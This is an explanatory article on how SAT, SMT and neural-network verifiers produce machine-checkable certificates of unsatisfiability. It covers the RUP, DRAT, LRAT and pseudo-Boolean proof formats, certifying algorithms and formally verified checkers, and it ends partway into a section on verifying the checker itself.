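# Checkable proofs from SAT solvers, SMT solvers and neural network verifiers

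## What does "unsatisfiable" mean, and why does it need a certificate?

Automated solvers are programs that decide whether a set of constraints has a solution. Engineers use them to check chip designs and software, security analysts use them to look for attack paths, and mathematicians have used them to settle combinatorial problems. The constraints often describe something unwanted, such as a crash or a successful attack, so people hope that no solution exists. A solver reports this with a single word, "unsatisfiable", often shortened to UNSAT. A certificate is a machine-readable proof that the solver writes alongside this verdict so that a separate, simpler program can confirm that the verdict is correct.

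In the simplest case the constraints form a Boolean formula, which combines true/false variables with "and", "or" and "not". Most solvers work on formulas of one particular shape. A clause is an "or" of variables and negated variables, and it holds when at least one of its parts is true. A formula in conjunctive normal form is a set of clauses that must all hold at once. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, uses an example with two variables, x and y, and four clauses:

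1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

An assignment gives every variable a value, and a satisfying assignment makes every clause true. Setting both x and y to true satisfies the first three clauses but breaks clause 4. Of the other three assignments, setting both variables to false breaks clause 1, making only y true breaks clause 2, and making only x true breaks clause 3. No assignment satisfies all four clauses, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

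Checking every assignment is hopeless for larger formulas, because n variables have 2ⁿ assignments, and 300 variables already have more assignments than there are atoms in the observable universe. A shorter argument also works here. If x is false, clause 1 forces y to be true, and clause 2 fails. So x must be true, but then clause 3 forces y to be true, and clause 4 fails. A solver's certificate for a large formula is mostly a long chain of small steps like these two.

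### Three kinds of solver

A SAT solver takes a Boolean formula, nearly always in conjunctive normal form, and looks for a satisfying assignment. It returns the assignment if it finds one and "unsatisfiable" if it has ruled out every assignment. It may run out of time and return neither. The user has to translate the problem into a formula. To check a circuit, for example, an engineer writes a formula whose satisfying assignments are exactly the inputs on which the circuit gives a wrong result.

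An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does the same for formulas that also involve numbers, bit-vectors (fixed-length strings of bits), functions and other data. A SAT solver treats "x > 0" and "x < 0" as two unrelated statements that might both be true. An SMT solver adds procedures that handle some arithmetic and can rule out the combination. Program verifiers depend heavily on SMT solvers. Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, translates a program and its specification into SMT queries and accepts the program if the solver z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query.

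A neural network verifier decides whether any input in a given region makes a network violate a stated property. The simplest kind of network consists of neurons arranged in layers, where the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and usually applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

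A toy network shows how safety turns into unsatisfiability. Let it have one input x, a layer of two neurons, and one output y:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the network counts as safe if y is at most 1 whenever x lies between −1 and 1. The query for a violation consists of the three equations above, the bounds −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and the negated property, y > 1. If x is zero or more, then h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so y = x. If x is negative, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −x, so y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1, which contradicts y > 1. The query is therefore unsatisfiable, and the network is safe for every x in the region, including values that were never tested. Each case requires only linear arithmetic, but k ReLU neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ cases, because each neuron can be on or off.

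Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the general form. For a network f, a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q on its outputs, the property is

for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)),

and the verifier looks for a counterexample, an x for which P(x) holds and Q(f(x)) does not. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, concerns a network that advises an aircraft how to avoid a collision. It takes five measurements, among them the distance and the relative speeds of the two aircraft, and chooses one of five advisories. One of the properties is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The verifier then has to search for a situation with such an intruder in which the network does give that advice. In VNN-LIB, the standard language for these queries, users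 have to do the negation themselves, so "unsatisfiable" is good news only if they have negated the property correctly.

### Why "no" is harder to check than "yes"

When a solver returns a satisfying assignment, anyone can check it by substituting the values into the formula and seeing whether each clause holds. Anyone can likewise check a counterexample to a network property by running the network on that input and looking at the output. These checks catch a wrong solution regardless of how the solver found it. An "unsatisfiable" answer comes with no values to substitute. As Philipp points out, many security analyses state their strongest results in this form (no attack on the protocol, no timing leak in the hardware), so a wrong answer gives false assurance where assurance matters most.

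Some problems avoid this difficulty because they have an easily checked witness for "no" as well as for "yes". *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys many of them, including solving linear equations. The system x + y = 1, 2x + 2y = 3 has no solution, and the multipliers 2 and −1 prove it, because twice the first equation minus the second gives 0 = −1. Such multipliers exist whenever a system of linear equations has no solution, and there is at most one per equation. For Boolean formulas, the corresponding witness is a proof. McConnell and colleagues note that a proof by resolution, a standard rule for deriving new clauses from old ones, may be exponentially long, although each step is easy to check.

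Whether a better format could make every such proof short is a central question in complexity theory. A yes/no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, where "short" means at most polynomial in the length of the input. "Is this formula satisfiable?" belongs to NP, with the satisfying assignment as the certificate. The class coNP contains the same questions with the answers swapped, such as "is this formula unsatisfiable?". The two classes are equal if every question with short, checkable certificates for "yes" also has them for "no", and only then.

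Cook and Reckhow (1979), in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, showed that NP equals coNP exactly when some format provides a short certificate for every unsatisfiable Boolean formula. Suppose such a format exists, and take any question in NP, such as whether a salesman can visit a list of cities within a given distance. By an earlier theorem of Cook's, a program can translate the question in polynomial time into a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the answer is "yes". If no such tour exists, the formula is unsatisfiable and has a short certificate, and anyone who repeats the translation can use that certificate as a proof that there is no tour. The same works for every other question in NP, so NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if the classes are equal, unsatisfiability is in NP and therefore has short certificates by definition.

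Cook and Reckhow stated the result for tautologies, formulas that are true under every assignment. It also covers unsatisfiable formulas, because a formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its negation is a tautology. Their definition of a proof system includes any format in which a program can check proofs in polynomial time, every true claim has at least one proof, and no false claim has any. The theorem therefore applies to any new format that meets these conditions. Cook and Reckhow also conjectured that none of the conventional systems has short proofs for all tautologies.

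In 1979 the best known upper bound on proof length was exponential for every proof system. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) improves on that bound for formulas with at most three variables per clause. It gives a deterministic algorithm that decides them in subexponential time, so a complete record of a run can serve as a certificate. The new bound is still far above polynomial, so the result does not settle whether NP equals coNP. It is also unlikely to help anyone who runs a solver. OpenAI published its own algorithm in the same week, and Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which covers any input that fits in a computer.

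All of this concerns the worst case, so the formulas people want to solve may still have certificates of manageable size. Many do, but nobody can guarantee it in advance, and some certificates take up terabytes.

### Certificates, checkers and what remains trusted

A checker is a program that reads the problem and the certificate and then accepts or rejects. Its most important property is soundness, which means that it never accepts a false claim. Completeness, which means that it accepts every correct certificate, matters much less. A checker that lacks some rule of arithmetic may reject a correct proof, but the user then has an answer without a guarantee, just as they would without a checker. A verdict of "not certified" therefore doesn't show whether the claim is true or false. Philipp, who had AI agents build checkers for several kinds of solver, explicitly leaves completeness out of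 the goals.

A sound checker accepts a certificate only if it proves the claim, even if the certificate comes from a buggy solver, a damaged disk or an attacker. If the checker rejects a certificate, the solver's answer may still be correct, because the error may be only in the certificate.

The trusted base consists of every component whose fault could let a false claim pass. For someone who accepts a solver's answer without checking it, this includes the entire solver. Someone who uses a checker has a smaller trusted base, which excludes the solver and the certificate but includes the checker, the code that reads the problem file, the compiler that built them and the machine they run on. The checker does not detect mistakes in the problem file itself.

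Proving the solver itself correct would be a stronger result, because it would cover every future answer, but it is much harder. Solvers are large, heavily optimised programs that their developers keep changing, and each change to the code would require a change to the proof. A checker needs none of the solver's search strategies, so it can stay small and unchanged while solvers improve. It can also be written in a slower language with a precisely defined meaning, which makes it more feasible to prove the checker correct. McConnell and colleagues describe the advantage of this method as showing only that one particular output is correct, without having to establish whether the program is.

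Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, who ran the widely used algorithm library LEDA, learned the need for certificates from a bug. In 1991 LEDA gained a program that tests whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without crossing edges. The underlying method was well known to be correct. Two years later, a researcher sent them a graph that the program had declared non-planar, along with a planar drawing of it. They needed some days to find the mistake, which came to light because the researcher happened to have a drawing. The program supplied a way to draw any graph it declared planar, but it gave users nothing to check when it declared a graph non-planar.

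Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that a program should justify its answers in a form the user can easily check. For a planar graph, which can be drawn without edges crossing, the justification is an embedding that describes such a drawing. For a non-planar graph, it is a piece of the graph that contains one of two small patterns that can't be drawn without a crossing, such as five points each joined to all the others. Kuratowski's theorem guarantees that every non-planar graph contains such a piece, but the user only needs to understand why the piece rules out a drawing without crossings.

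Algorithms that deliver a witness with every output are now called certifying algorithms. With such an algorithm, a wrong output goes unnoticed only if the checker misses the flaw in the witness. LEDA adopted certifying algorithms as a general principle around 1995, according to *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019). Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues later proved several of LEDA's checkers correct by machine in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013). At the time, they considered the algorithms themselves out of reach for automatic verification tools.

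Producing a certificate can make a program slower. For some graph problems the witness takes almost no extra time, but McConnell and colleagues report in their survey that certification made planarity testing two to ten times slower. For testing whether a graph stays connected after the removal of any two points, the best certifying method they knew took quadratic time, while ordinary methods took linear time. If the solver is wrong, the user learns that the answer is unusable, but the checker cannot supply a correct one.

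A second line of work began with the problem of running untrusted code. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) uses proof-carrying code to let an operating system run programs from unknown sources inside its kernel, where a bad program can do the most damage. The system publishes a safety policy, and whoever supplies a program must attach a formal proof that the program obeys it. Finding the proof may be slow and difficult, but the supplier does that work. The system only has to check the proof once, before the program runs.

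Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code*, published the following year, gives the details. The receiver uses the program's instructions to compute a logical statement, the verification condition, which implies that the program is safe. The attached proof must prove that statement. Because the receiver computes the statement from the code it received, an attacker can't use a valid proof about some other, harmless program. If someone tampers with both the code and the proof and the check still succeeds, the altered program is also safe. The receiver has to trust its own policy and a simple proof checker, but doesn't need to know anything about who wrote the program.

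## How does a SAT solver write a proof that a small program can check?

The clauses a SAT solver derives during its search already form a proof, so it does not have to construct one afterwards. In the simplest certificate format, the solver just writes these clauses to a file in the order it derives them.

### Unit propagation and clause learning

A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause is an "or" of literals. If all but one of a clause's literals are false, the remaining one must be true for the clause to hold. Unit propagation applies this rule repeatedly, because each value it sets may make literals in other clauses false and so force further values. It stops when no clause forces a new value, or when it reaches a conflict, a clause whose literals are all false. The name comes from unit clauses, which contain a single literal and force it to be true from the start.

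Nearly all modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses a value for some variable, runs unit propagation, guesses another value, and so on. Whenever propagation forces a value, the solver records the clause that forced it, called the reason. When the solver reaches a conflict, it derives a new clause that rules out the combination of values that caused the conflict. It adds this learned clause to the formula, undoes some of its guesses and continues.

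The solver derives the learned clause by resolution, which combines "A or v" and "B or not v" into "A or B", where A and B stand for the remaining literals. This is valid because v and "not v" can't both be true, so at least one of the two clauses needs a true literal from A or B. The solver starts with the clause that failed and resolves it with the reason for its most recently forced variable. It repeats this with each result until the clause has a useful form.

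The four clauses from the previous section show the whole process:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

If the solver guesses that x is false, it reaches the conflict in clause 2 from the previous section. Resolving clause 2 with clause 1, which forced y to be true, removes y and leaves x. The solver learns the unit clause x and takes back its guess. Propagation from x alone then leads to the other conflict, in clause 4. The solver has no guess left to take back, so the formula is unsatisfiable. In resolution terms, it has derived the empty clause, which can't be true because it has no literals.

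### The RUP check

A checker can confirm a learned clause without knowing which guesses led to it. The check is called reverse unit propagation, or RUP. It takes the set of clauses that the checker already has, B, and a new clause C:

1. Set every literal of C to false.
2. If all literals of some clause in B are false, accept C and add it to B.
3. If some clause in B has one unassigned literal and its other literals are all false, set that literal to true and go back to step 2.
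4. Otherwise, reject C.

Iser and Schreiber (2025) explain in *Practical SAT Solving* why the check is sound. If propagation reaches a conflict, no assignment satisfies B while making C false, so every assignment that satisfies B also satisfies C.

Learned clauses pass because the solver found them through a conflict of this kind. When the checker makes the literals of a learned clause false, the reason clauses that the solver resolved force the same values and lead to the same conflict. Many techniques for simplifying formulas also produce clauses that pass. According to Iser and Schreiber, almost all clauses that the solver CaDiCaL produces with its default settings have this property.

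The check rejects some clauses that follow from B. For example, the empty clause follows from the four-clause formula, since the formula is unsatisfiable. But the empty clause has no literals to set to false, and the formula has no unit clause, so propagation never starts. A certificate has to include the intermediate clause x first. The search takes a lot of computation because the solver has to find a series of intermediate clauses where propagation alone gets from each one to the next.

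### The same proof with and without hints

SAT solvers usually read formulas in a text format called DIMACS, which numbers the variables, marks negation with a minus sign and ends each clause with a zero. With x as variable 1 and y as variable 2, the clause "x or not y" becomes the line `1 -2 0`. A clause's position in the file is its identifier, so the four clauses keep the numbers 1 to 4.

In the LRAT format, the certificate has two lines:

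```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

Each line contains an identifier for the new clause, the clause's literals, a zero, the hints and a final zero, in that order. The hints are the identifiers of the clauses that propagation needs, listed in the order it uses them.

The first line adds clause 5, which contains only x, with the hints 1 and 2. The checker sets x to false and goes to clause 1, where only y is left, so it sets y to true. It then goes to clause 2, where both literals are false, so it accepts clause 5. The second line adds clause 6, which is empty, with the hints 5, 3 and 4. Clause 5 forces x to be true, clause 3 forces y to be true, and clause 4 is then false. The checker accepts the empty clause and reports that the formula is unsatisfiable.

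A bad hint can make the checker reject a certificate, but can't make it accept a false one. The checker rejects a step if a hint points to a clause that still has two unassigned literals, or to one that doesn't exist.

DRAT is an older format without identifiers and hints. The same proof in DRAT is shorter:

```
1 0
0
```

For the first line, the checker now has to find for itself that clauses 1 and 2 lead to a conflict. This is trivial with four clauses, but in a large formula every newly assigned variable may turn any clause that contains it into a unit clause or a conflict, and the checker has to find those clauses. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) points out that a single step may take thousands of such propagations. To reduce the work, checkers borrow a technique from solvers: they watch only two literals of each clause and return to the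 clause only when one of the two becomes false. This makes DRAT checking feasible, but it adds a good part of a solver's machinery to the trusted base.

### Steps that do not follow from the formula

Both formats also allow a second kind of step, called resolution asymmetric tautology, which is the "RAT" in their names. A RAT step may add a clause that doesn't follow from the formula, as long as adding it can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

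Let F be the current set of clauses, C the new clause and p one of its literals, called the pivot. C has the RAT property on p if, for every clause D in F that contains "not p", adding the other literals of D to C gives a clause that passes the RUP check against F.

For example, a RAT step can add the clause x to a formula whose only clause is "x or y". No clause contains "not x", so there is nothing to check and the step is valid. The new formula still has solutions, but it is not equivalent to the old one, because the assignment with x false and y true satisfies only the old formula.

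This works in general because any solution of F that the new clause excludes can be changed into one that it allows. Suppose an assignment satisfies F but makes every literal of C false. Making p true satisfies C and can falsify only clauses that contain "not p". Let D be such a clause. The RUP check showed that the clause made of C and the rest of D follows from F, so the original assignment satisfied it. Since all literals of C were false, a literal in the rest of D must have been true. That literal is still true after the change, so D still holds.

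Cruz-Filipe and colleagues illustrate the check with an unsatisfiable formula of eight clauses over four variables:

```
1:  1  2 -3      5: -1 -3 -4
2: -1 -2  3      6:  1  3  4
3:  2  3 -4      7: -1  2  4
4: -2 -3  4      8:  1 -2 -4
```

The first line of the LRAT certificate adds a clause that consists of variable 1 alone:

```
9 1 0 -2 6 8 -5 1 8 -7 6 1 0
```

An ordinary RUP check would fail here because, when variable 1 is false, clauses 1, 6 and 8 each still have two unassigned literals, so nothing propagates. The negative hints −2, −5 and −7 list the clauses that contain the negated pivot, and each is followed by the hints for its own check. For clause 2, the checker sets variable 1 to false and makes the clause's other literals false, so variable 2 is true and variable 3 is false. Clause 6 then forces variable 4 to be true, which makes every literal in clause 8 false. The checks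 for clauses 5 and 7 work the same way. With this step, the whole proof adds three clauses, compared with five in the paper's proof without RAT.

A RUP step depends only on the clauses listed in its hints, but a RAT step depends on every clause that contains the negated pivot. For a RAT step, a checker therefore also has to check that none of these clauses is missing from the certificate.

### Pigeonhole formulas and new variables

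That example saves only two clauses, but for some formulas the saving is enormous. The best-known of these formulas state that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with at most one pigeon per hole. Each combination of a pigeon and a hole has a variable that is true if the pigeon sits in that hole. One clause per pigeon requires it to sit in some hole, and for each hole, one clause per pair of pigeons forbids them to share it. Eleven pigeons and ten holes give 110 variables and 561 clauses.

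People can quickly see by counting that such a formula is unsatisfiable, but resolution has no short way to express this counting argument. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution proof of a pigeonhole formula has length exponential in n. Certificates that contain only RUP steps are also exponentially long, because each RUP step can be replaced by a chain of resolution steps with at most one step per variable. A solver that learns clauses only by resolution therefore needs exponential time on these formulas, regardless of which guesses it makes.

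Stephen Cook had shown in 1976 that the pigeonhole formula has short proofs if they may introduce new variables. His proof removes one pigeon and one hole at a time. If a pigeon sits in the last hole, it moves to the hole of the last pigeon, and the last pigeon and the last hole are removed. The proof introduces a new variable q for each remaining pigeon i and hole j. The variable is true if pigeon i was already in hole j, or if pigeon i was in the last hole and the last pigeon was in hole j. Resolution then uses these definitions to derive the clauses of the pigeonhole formula for n pigeons and n − 1 holes. The proof repeats this until two pigeons have to share one hole, and its total length is polynomial in n.

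A definition doesn't follow from the formula, because the formula says nothing about q. But RAT steps can add it. Let a stand for "pigeon i was in hole j", b for "pigeon i was in the last hole" and c for "the last pigeon was in hole j". The definition of q then consists of four clauses:

- q or not a
- q or not b or not c
- not q or a or b
- not q or a or c

The first two clauses have the RAT property on q because no clause contains "not q" yet. The last two have it on "not q" because joining either of them to either of the first two, with q removed, produces a clause that contains both a variable and its negation, so it is always true.

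RAT steps allow short proofs, but a solver still has to find the right definitions, and most solvers don't look for any. Pollitt, Fleury and Biere (2023) note in *Faster LRAT Checking than Solving with CaDiCaL* that neither CaDiCaL nor any top solver in the two preceding SAT Competitions used reasoning that requires RAT. The competition is an annual contest in which solvers run on the same formulas. RAT steps matter mainly for certain simplifications of the formula before or during the search, and for symmetry breaking.

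### Deletion, backward checking and trimming

Each additional clause slows down propagation, so a solver regularly discards learned clauses that seem useless. A checker that kept them all would soon be propagating over many more clauses than the solver did, so certificates record deletions too. Pollitt's *Efficient Certificate Checking* shows this on the four-clause formula. After the solver has learned x, clauses 1 and 2 hold automatically, and the LRAT line `5 d 1 2 0` deletes both. *Bridging the Gap Between Easy Generation and Efficient Verification of Unsatisfiability Proofs*, by Heule, Hunt and Wetzler, reports a test in which deletion information reduced checking time by an order of magnitude on medium to hard formulas.

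The checker doesn't need to justify deletions, because removing a constraint can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) explains that this gives a simple soundness argument for the whole format. RUP steps, RAT steps and deletions all preserve satisfiability, so if the original formula had a solution, every later set of clauses would have one too, and none could contain the empty clause. A wrong deletion may remove a clause that a later step needs, but then the checker rejects the certificate.

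Most learned clauses are not needed to derive the final contradiction. Suppose the solver had also learned "not y" from clauses 2 and 4 in the small example. That step is correct, but the empty clause follows from clauses 5, 3 and 4 without it. A forward checker checks every step in the certificate from beginning to end, including this one. A backward checker starts at the empty clause, marks the clauses used to derive it, and works towards the beginning. It checks only the marked steps, and marks the clauses that each one uses. Trimming then removes the unmarked steps from the certificate.

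LRAT makes trimming much easier, because the hints already list the clauses each step uses. The tool lrat-trim by Pollitt and colleagues follows the identifiers back from the empty clause without reading any literals. It often reduces certificates by a factor of two to three. On a family of Sudoku formulas, 99% of the certificate was unnecessary, while in some other cases more than 80% of the clauses were needed. Working backwards takes more memory, because the checker has to hold the entire certificate. A forward checker can discard each deleted clause, so it needs no more memory than the solver did.

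### From resolution proofs to solvers that write hints

The first independently checkable certificates were resolution proofs, which list each new clause with the clauses it was resolved from. Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues describe them as a significant burden for both solver and checker in *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026). The SAT Competition's organisers dropped resolution formats, explaining in *Certified UNSAT* (2020) that no recent participant had shown interest in them because such proofs are too complicated to produce and take up too much space.

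In 2003 Goldberg and Novikov proposed listing only the learned clauses and letting the checker reconstruct the rest. *Producing and Verifying Extremely Large Propositional Refutations* developed this idea into the RUP format. RUP required very little work from solver developers, because a solver already has every learned clause. DRUP added deletions. In *DRAT-trim*, Wetzler, Heule and Hunt (2014) published the DRAT format, which added RAT steps, together with a checker. According to the abstract of a seminar talk on *DRAT-trim* (2014), the tool could validate every solving and preprocessing technique known at the time, and checking took about as long as solving.

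The SAT Competition spread these formats. It first required certificates in 2013, in special tracks for unsatisfiable formulas. Participants could choose among several formats, and all chose one based on RUP, according to the competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014). From 2014, DRAT was the only option. Fazekas, Pollitt and colleagues report in *Certifying Incremental SAT Solving* that certificates have been mandatory in the main track since 2016.

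The next formats moved work back from the checker to whoever produces the certificate. GRIT gave every clause an identifier and every RUP step a list of hints, and LRAT added RAT steps, which GRIT lacked. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues wanted a checker simple enough to verify with a theorem prover, and they built two such checkers. They thought that writing LRAT directly would slow solvers down considerably, increase their memory use and require complicated code, so they extended DRAT-trim to do the conversion. The solver writes DRAT, DRAT-trim searches for the propagations and writes LRAT, and a small verified checker checks the result. DRAT-trim doesn't need to be trusted, because the verified checker would catch its errors, but the search still takes as much computation as before.

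Pollitt and colleagues showed that this concern about solvers was mostly unfounded. During conflict analysis, the solver resolves the failed clause with a series of reason clauses. The hints need exactly these clauses, including the failed one, so the solver only has to write them down in reverse order. In the small example, it starts with clause 2 and resolves it with clause 1, which gives the hints 1, 2.

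Some simplifications need more care. If the clauses "not A or B", "not B or C" and "not C or A" are present, then A, B and C always have the same value, and the solver can replace A by B everywhere. A DRAT certificate just lists the changed clauses, but for LRAT the solver also has to work out hints for each of them. When "A or D" becomes "B or D", for example, the hints are "not A or B" and the old clause. The whole extension of CaDiCaL took around two months, including two weeks to add the hints.

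Pollitt and colleagues ran their timings on the 127 formulas that solvers had shown to be unsatisfiable in the 2022 competition. Writing LRAT instead of DRAT slowed CaDiCaL down by 5% on average, not counting the time to store the larger files. They then measured the whole process, including conversion or trimming and a final run of a verified checker. On average, certification added 30% to the solving time with LRAT, 125% with FRAT (an intermediate format in which hints are optional) and 180% with DRAT.

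A few cases were far from the averages. CaDiCaL solved one formula from Amazon Web Services in under ten minutes, but converting its proof from FRAT to LRAT took nearly ten hours, even on a computer twice as fast. Pollitt and colleagues could not explain this and reported it to the converter's developers.

Solvers in the main track of the SAT Competition still have to provide certificates, but their developers can now choose the format. The SAT Competition's *Output Format* lists four pipelines for 2026 that end in a verified checker. Solvers have 5,000 seconds and 32 GB of memory per formula. A solver is out of the competition if the chosen checker finds one of its proofs incorrect, according to the SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*. In 2024, a formula merely counted as unsolved if its certificate took too long to check, according to *SAT Competition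 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024), so developers had a reason to care about checking time as well as solving time.

Parallel solvers don't have to provide certificates of unsatisfiability. In 2026 the research group SAtRes entered two versions of its parallel solver Mallob, only one of which checked its proofs while running. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports that the version with checking performed significantly worse. It also used different solvers internally, so the checking may not explain the whole gap.

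### Counting with inequalities

Clauses are poorly suited to some kinds of reasoning. A parity constraint, for example, requires an odd number of the variables in some set to be true, and expressing one on k variables takes 2ᵏ⁻¹ clauses. A solver can combine such constraints quickly by treating them as linear equations, but a DRAT certificate has to justify the result clause by clause. Gocht and Nordström (2022) write in *Certifying Parity Reasoning Efficiently Using Pseudo-Boolean Proofs* that DRAT can in theory justify parity reasoning, counting and symmetry breaking with at most polynomial extra work, but that the overhead seems prohibitive in practice.

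VeriPB checks a different kind of proof, whose steps are pseudo-Boolean constraints. These are linear inequalities with integer coefficients over variables that are 0 for false and 1 for true. The negation of x is 1 − x, so every clause can be written as such an inequality. The clause "x or not y", for example, becomes x + (1 − y) ≥ 1. The rules come from a proof system called cutting planes. A proof may add two inequalities, multiply an inequality by a positive integer, or divide one by a positive integer and round up. Rounding is valid because the variables only take whole values.

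Three pigeons and two holes are enough to show how this allows a proof to count. Let a, b and c be true if pigeons 1, 2 and 3 sit in the first hole, and d, e and f if they sit in the second. Write a′ for 1 − a, and likewise for the others. The formula has nine constraints:

- Each pigeon needs a hole (1 to 3): a + d ≥ 1, b + e ≥ 1, c + f ≥ 1
- No two share the first hole (4 to 6): a′ + b′ ≥ 1, a′ + c′ ≥ 1, b′ + c′ ≥ 1
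- No two share the second hole (7 to 9): d′ + e′ ≥ 1, d′ + f′ ≥ 1, e′ + f′ ≥ 1

Adding constraints 4 to 6 gives 2a′ + 2b′ + 2c′ ≥ 3. Dividing by 2 gives 3/2 on the right, which rounds up to 2:

a′ + b′ + c′ ≥ 2

So at least two of the three pigeons are not in the first hole. The same steps give d′ + e′ + f′ ≥ 2 for the second hole. Now add these two inequalities to constraints 1 to 3. On the left, each variable meets its negation, and since a + a′ = 1 and so on, the left side is 6. The right side is 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. The result is 6 ≥ 7, which is a contradiction. In VeriPB's notation the proof takes three lines:

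```
pol 4 5 + 6 + 2 d;
pol 7 8 + 9 + 2 d;
pol 10 11 + 1 + 2 + 3 +;
```

The numbers refer to constraints, except the 2 before each `d`, which is the divisor. The first two lines create constraints 10 and 11. The proof grows only polynomially with the number of pigeons and introduces no new variables.

VeriPB also has a RUP rule, and its unit propagation is stronger than unit propagation on clauses. *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB for the SAT Competition 2026* (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2026) gives the example x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ + 4x₄ + 5x₅ ≥ 7. If x₅ is false, x₄ must be true even though x₁, x₂ and x₃ are still unassigned, because those three terms add up to at most 6.

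For parity reasoning, Gocht and Nordström combined inequalities with new variables and added the method to the solver MiniSat. Compared with DRAT, proof size, writing time and checking time all fell by orders of magnitude. Only solvers that use such reasoning benefit. According to the VeriPB documentation, developers should stay with DRAT if it can efficiently express everything their solver does.

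### Symmetry and optimisation

The pigeonhole formula stays the same if the two holes swap names. A solver can waste time on such symmetries, because after ruling out one arrangement it may still examine all its symmetric copies. Symmetry breaking adds constraints that exclude these copies. The constraints don't follow from the formula, since they exclude some of its solutions if it has any. So a certificate has to show that if the formula has a solution, at least one solution also satisfies the added constraints.

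A RAT step repairs an excluded solution by changing one variable. Substitution redundancy allows any repair that a substitution can describe, including swaps of variables. Let ω be a substitution that replaces variables by other literals or by fixed values. A constraint C is substitution redundant for a formula F if

F and not C together imply (F and C) after substitution by ω.

Suppose an assignment satisfies F but violates C. By this condition, it satisfies F and C once ω has been applied to them. A new assignment then satisfies the original F and C if it gives each variable the value that the old assignment gives to whatever ω puts in that variable's place. Gocht and Nordström prove that a suitable ω exists for every constraint that can be added without losing satisfiability. The certificate has to supply ω, because finding it can be as hard as solving the formula. Checking the implication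 can be just as hard, so the checker accepts it only if simple rules such as unit propagation can confirm it.

Anders, Codel and Heule (2026), in *Orbitopal Fixing in SAT*, apply this to pigeons. With three pigeons and two holes, the goal is to add "not a", which keeps pigeon 1 out of the first hole. The substitution swaps the holes. It exchanges b with e and c with f, and it sets a to false and d to true. The checker assumes that a is true, which by propagation makes b and c false. It then looks at each clause after the substitution:

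- "a or d" is true, because d is true.
- "b or e" becomes "e or b", which is already in the formula, and "c or f" works in the same way.
- The clauses about the first hole that contain "not a" are true. The remaining one becomes "not e or not f", which is also in the formula.
- "not d or not e" becomes "not b", and "not d or not f" becomes "not c". Both hold because b and c are false.
- "not e or not f" becomes "not b or not c", which is in the formula.

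The new clause "not a" is itself true after the substitution, so the step is valid. This step also finishes the proof. If a is false, d must be true, so e and f are false, b and c are true, and pigeons 2 and 3 share the first hole.

For larger formulas of this kind, the method can fix many variables at once. Because the holes are interchangeable, pigeon 1 can go into the last hole, pigeon 2 into one of the last two, and so on. Anders, Codel and Heule built this into Satsuma, a tool that breaks symmetries before the solver starts. It adds only unit clauses and takes less than 1% of the average solving time. According to SAtRes, a combination of Satsuma and the solver Kissat won the main track of the 2026 competition with 276 solved formulas.

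Other kinds of symmetry need longer constraints, which typically keep only the smallest of several equivalent solutions under some ordering. VeriPB's dominance rule allows such constraints. The proof must first define an ordering and show that it is valid. It may then add a constraint if every solution that violates the constraint can be turned into a strictly smaller one. Early proofs of this kind were slow to check. *Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders With Auxiliary Variables* (2025) gives a method whose checking time for breaking one symmetry grows linearly with the number of variables in the ordering. With the previous method, checking time grew at least quadratically, and up to cubically if the symmetry moved most of the variables.

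Claiming that a solution to an optimisation problem is optimal includes claiming that no better solution exists, which is an unsatisfiability claim. Suppose a solver is minimising a whole-number objective and finds a solution with value 12. The proof can add the constraint that the value is at most 11 and then derive a contradiction, which shows that no solution has a value below 12. The solution itself is easy to check, so the two checks together establish that 12 is the optimum.

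Deletions need more care here than in SAT certificates, because if the proof drops a constraint, an assignment that violates the original problem might count as a solution. VeriPB therefore keeps the original constraints in a separate core set. To delete one safely, the proof has to show that the remaining core constraints make it redundant, without worsening the best achievable objective value. Competition solvers that only prove unsatisfiability can skip this check.

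VeriPB accepts many shortcuts, such as RUP steps without hints, so it has to search just as a DRAT checker does. For the competition, it translates the solver's proof into a more restricted format with explicit hints. A verified checker called CakePB then reads the translated proof and makes the final decision on whether to accept it.

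## How can the checking program itself be verified?

A bug in the checker could make it accept a false certificate. Its developers can test it on many certificates, but to rule out such a bug they have to prove that it accepts no false certificate, whatever the input. They do this with a proof assistant, a program that lets people write definitions and proofs and checks every step. In most proof assistants, a small component called the kernel does the final check of each proof, so bugs elsewhere in the assistant can't produce a false theorem.

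### The soundness theorem

A verified checker comes with a proof of this statement:

For every formula F and every certificate P, if check(F, P) returns true, then no assignment satisfies F.

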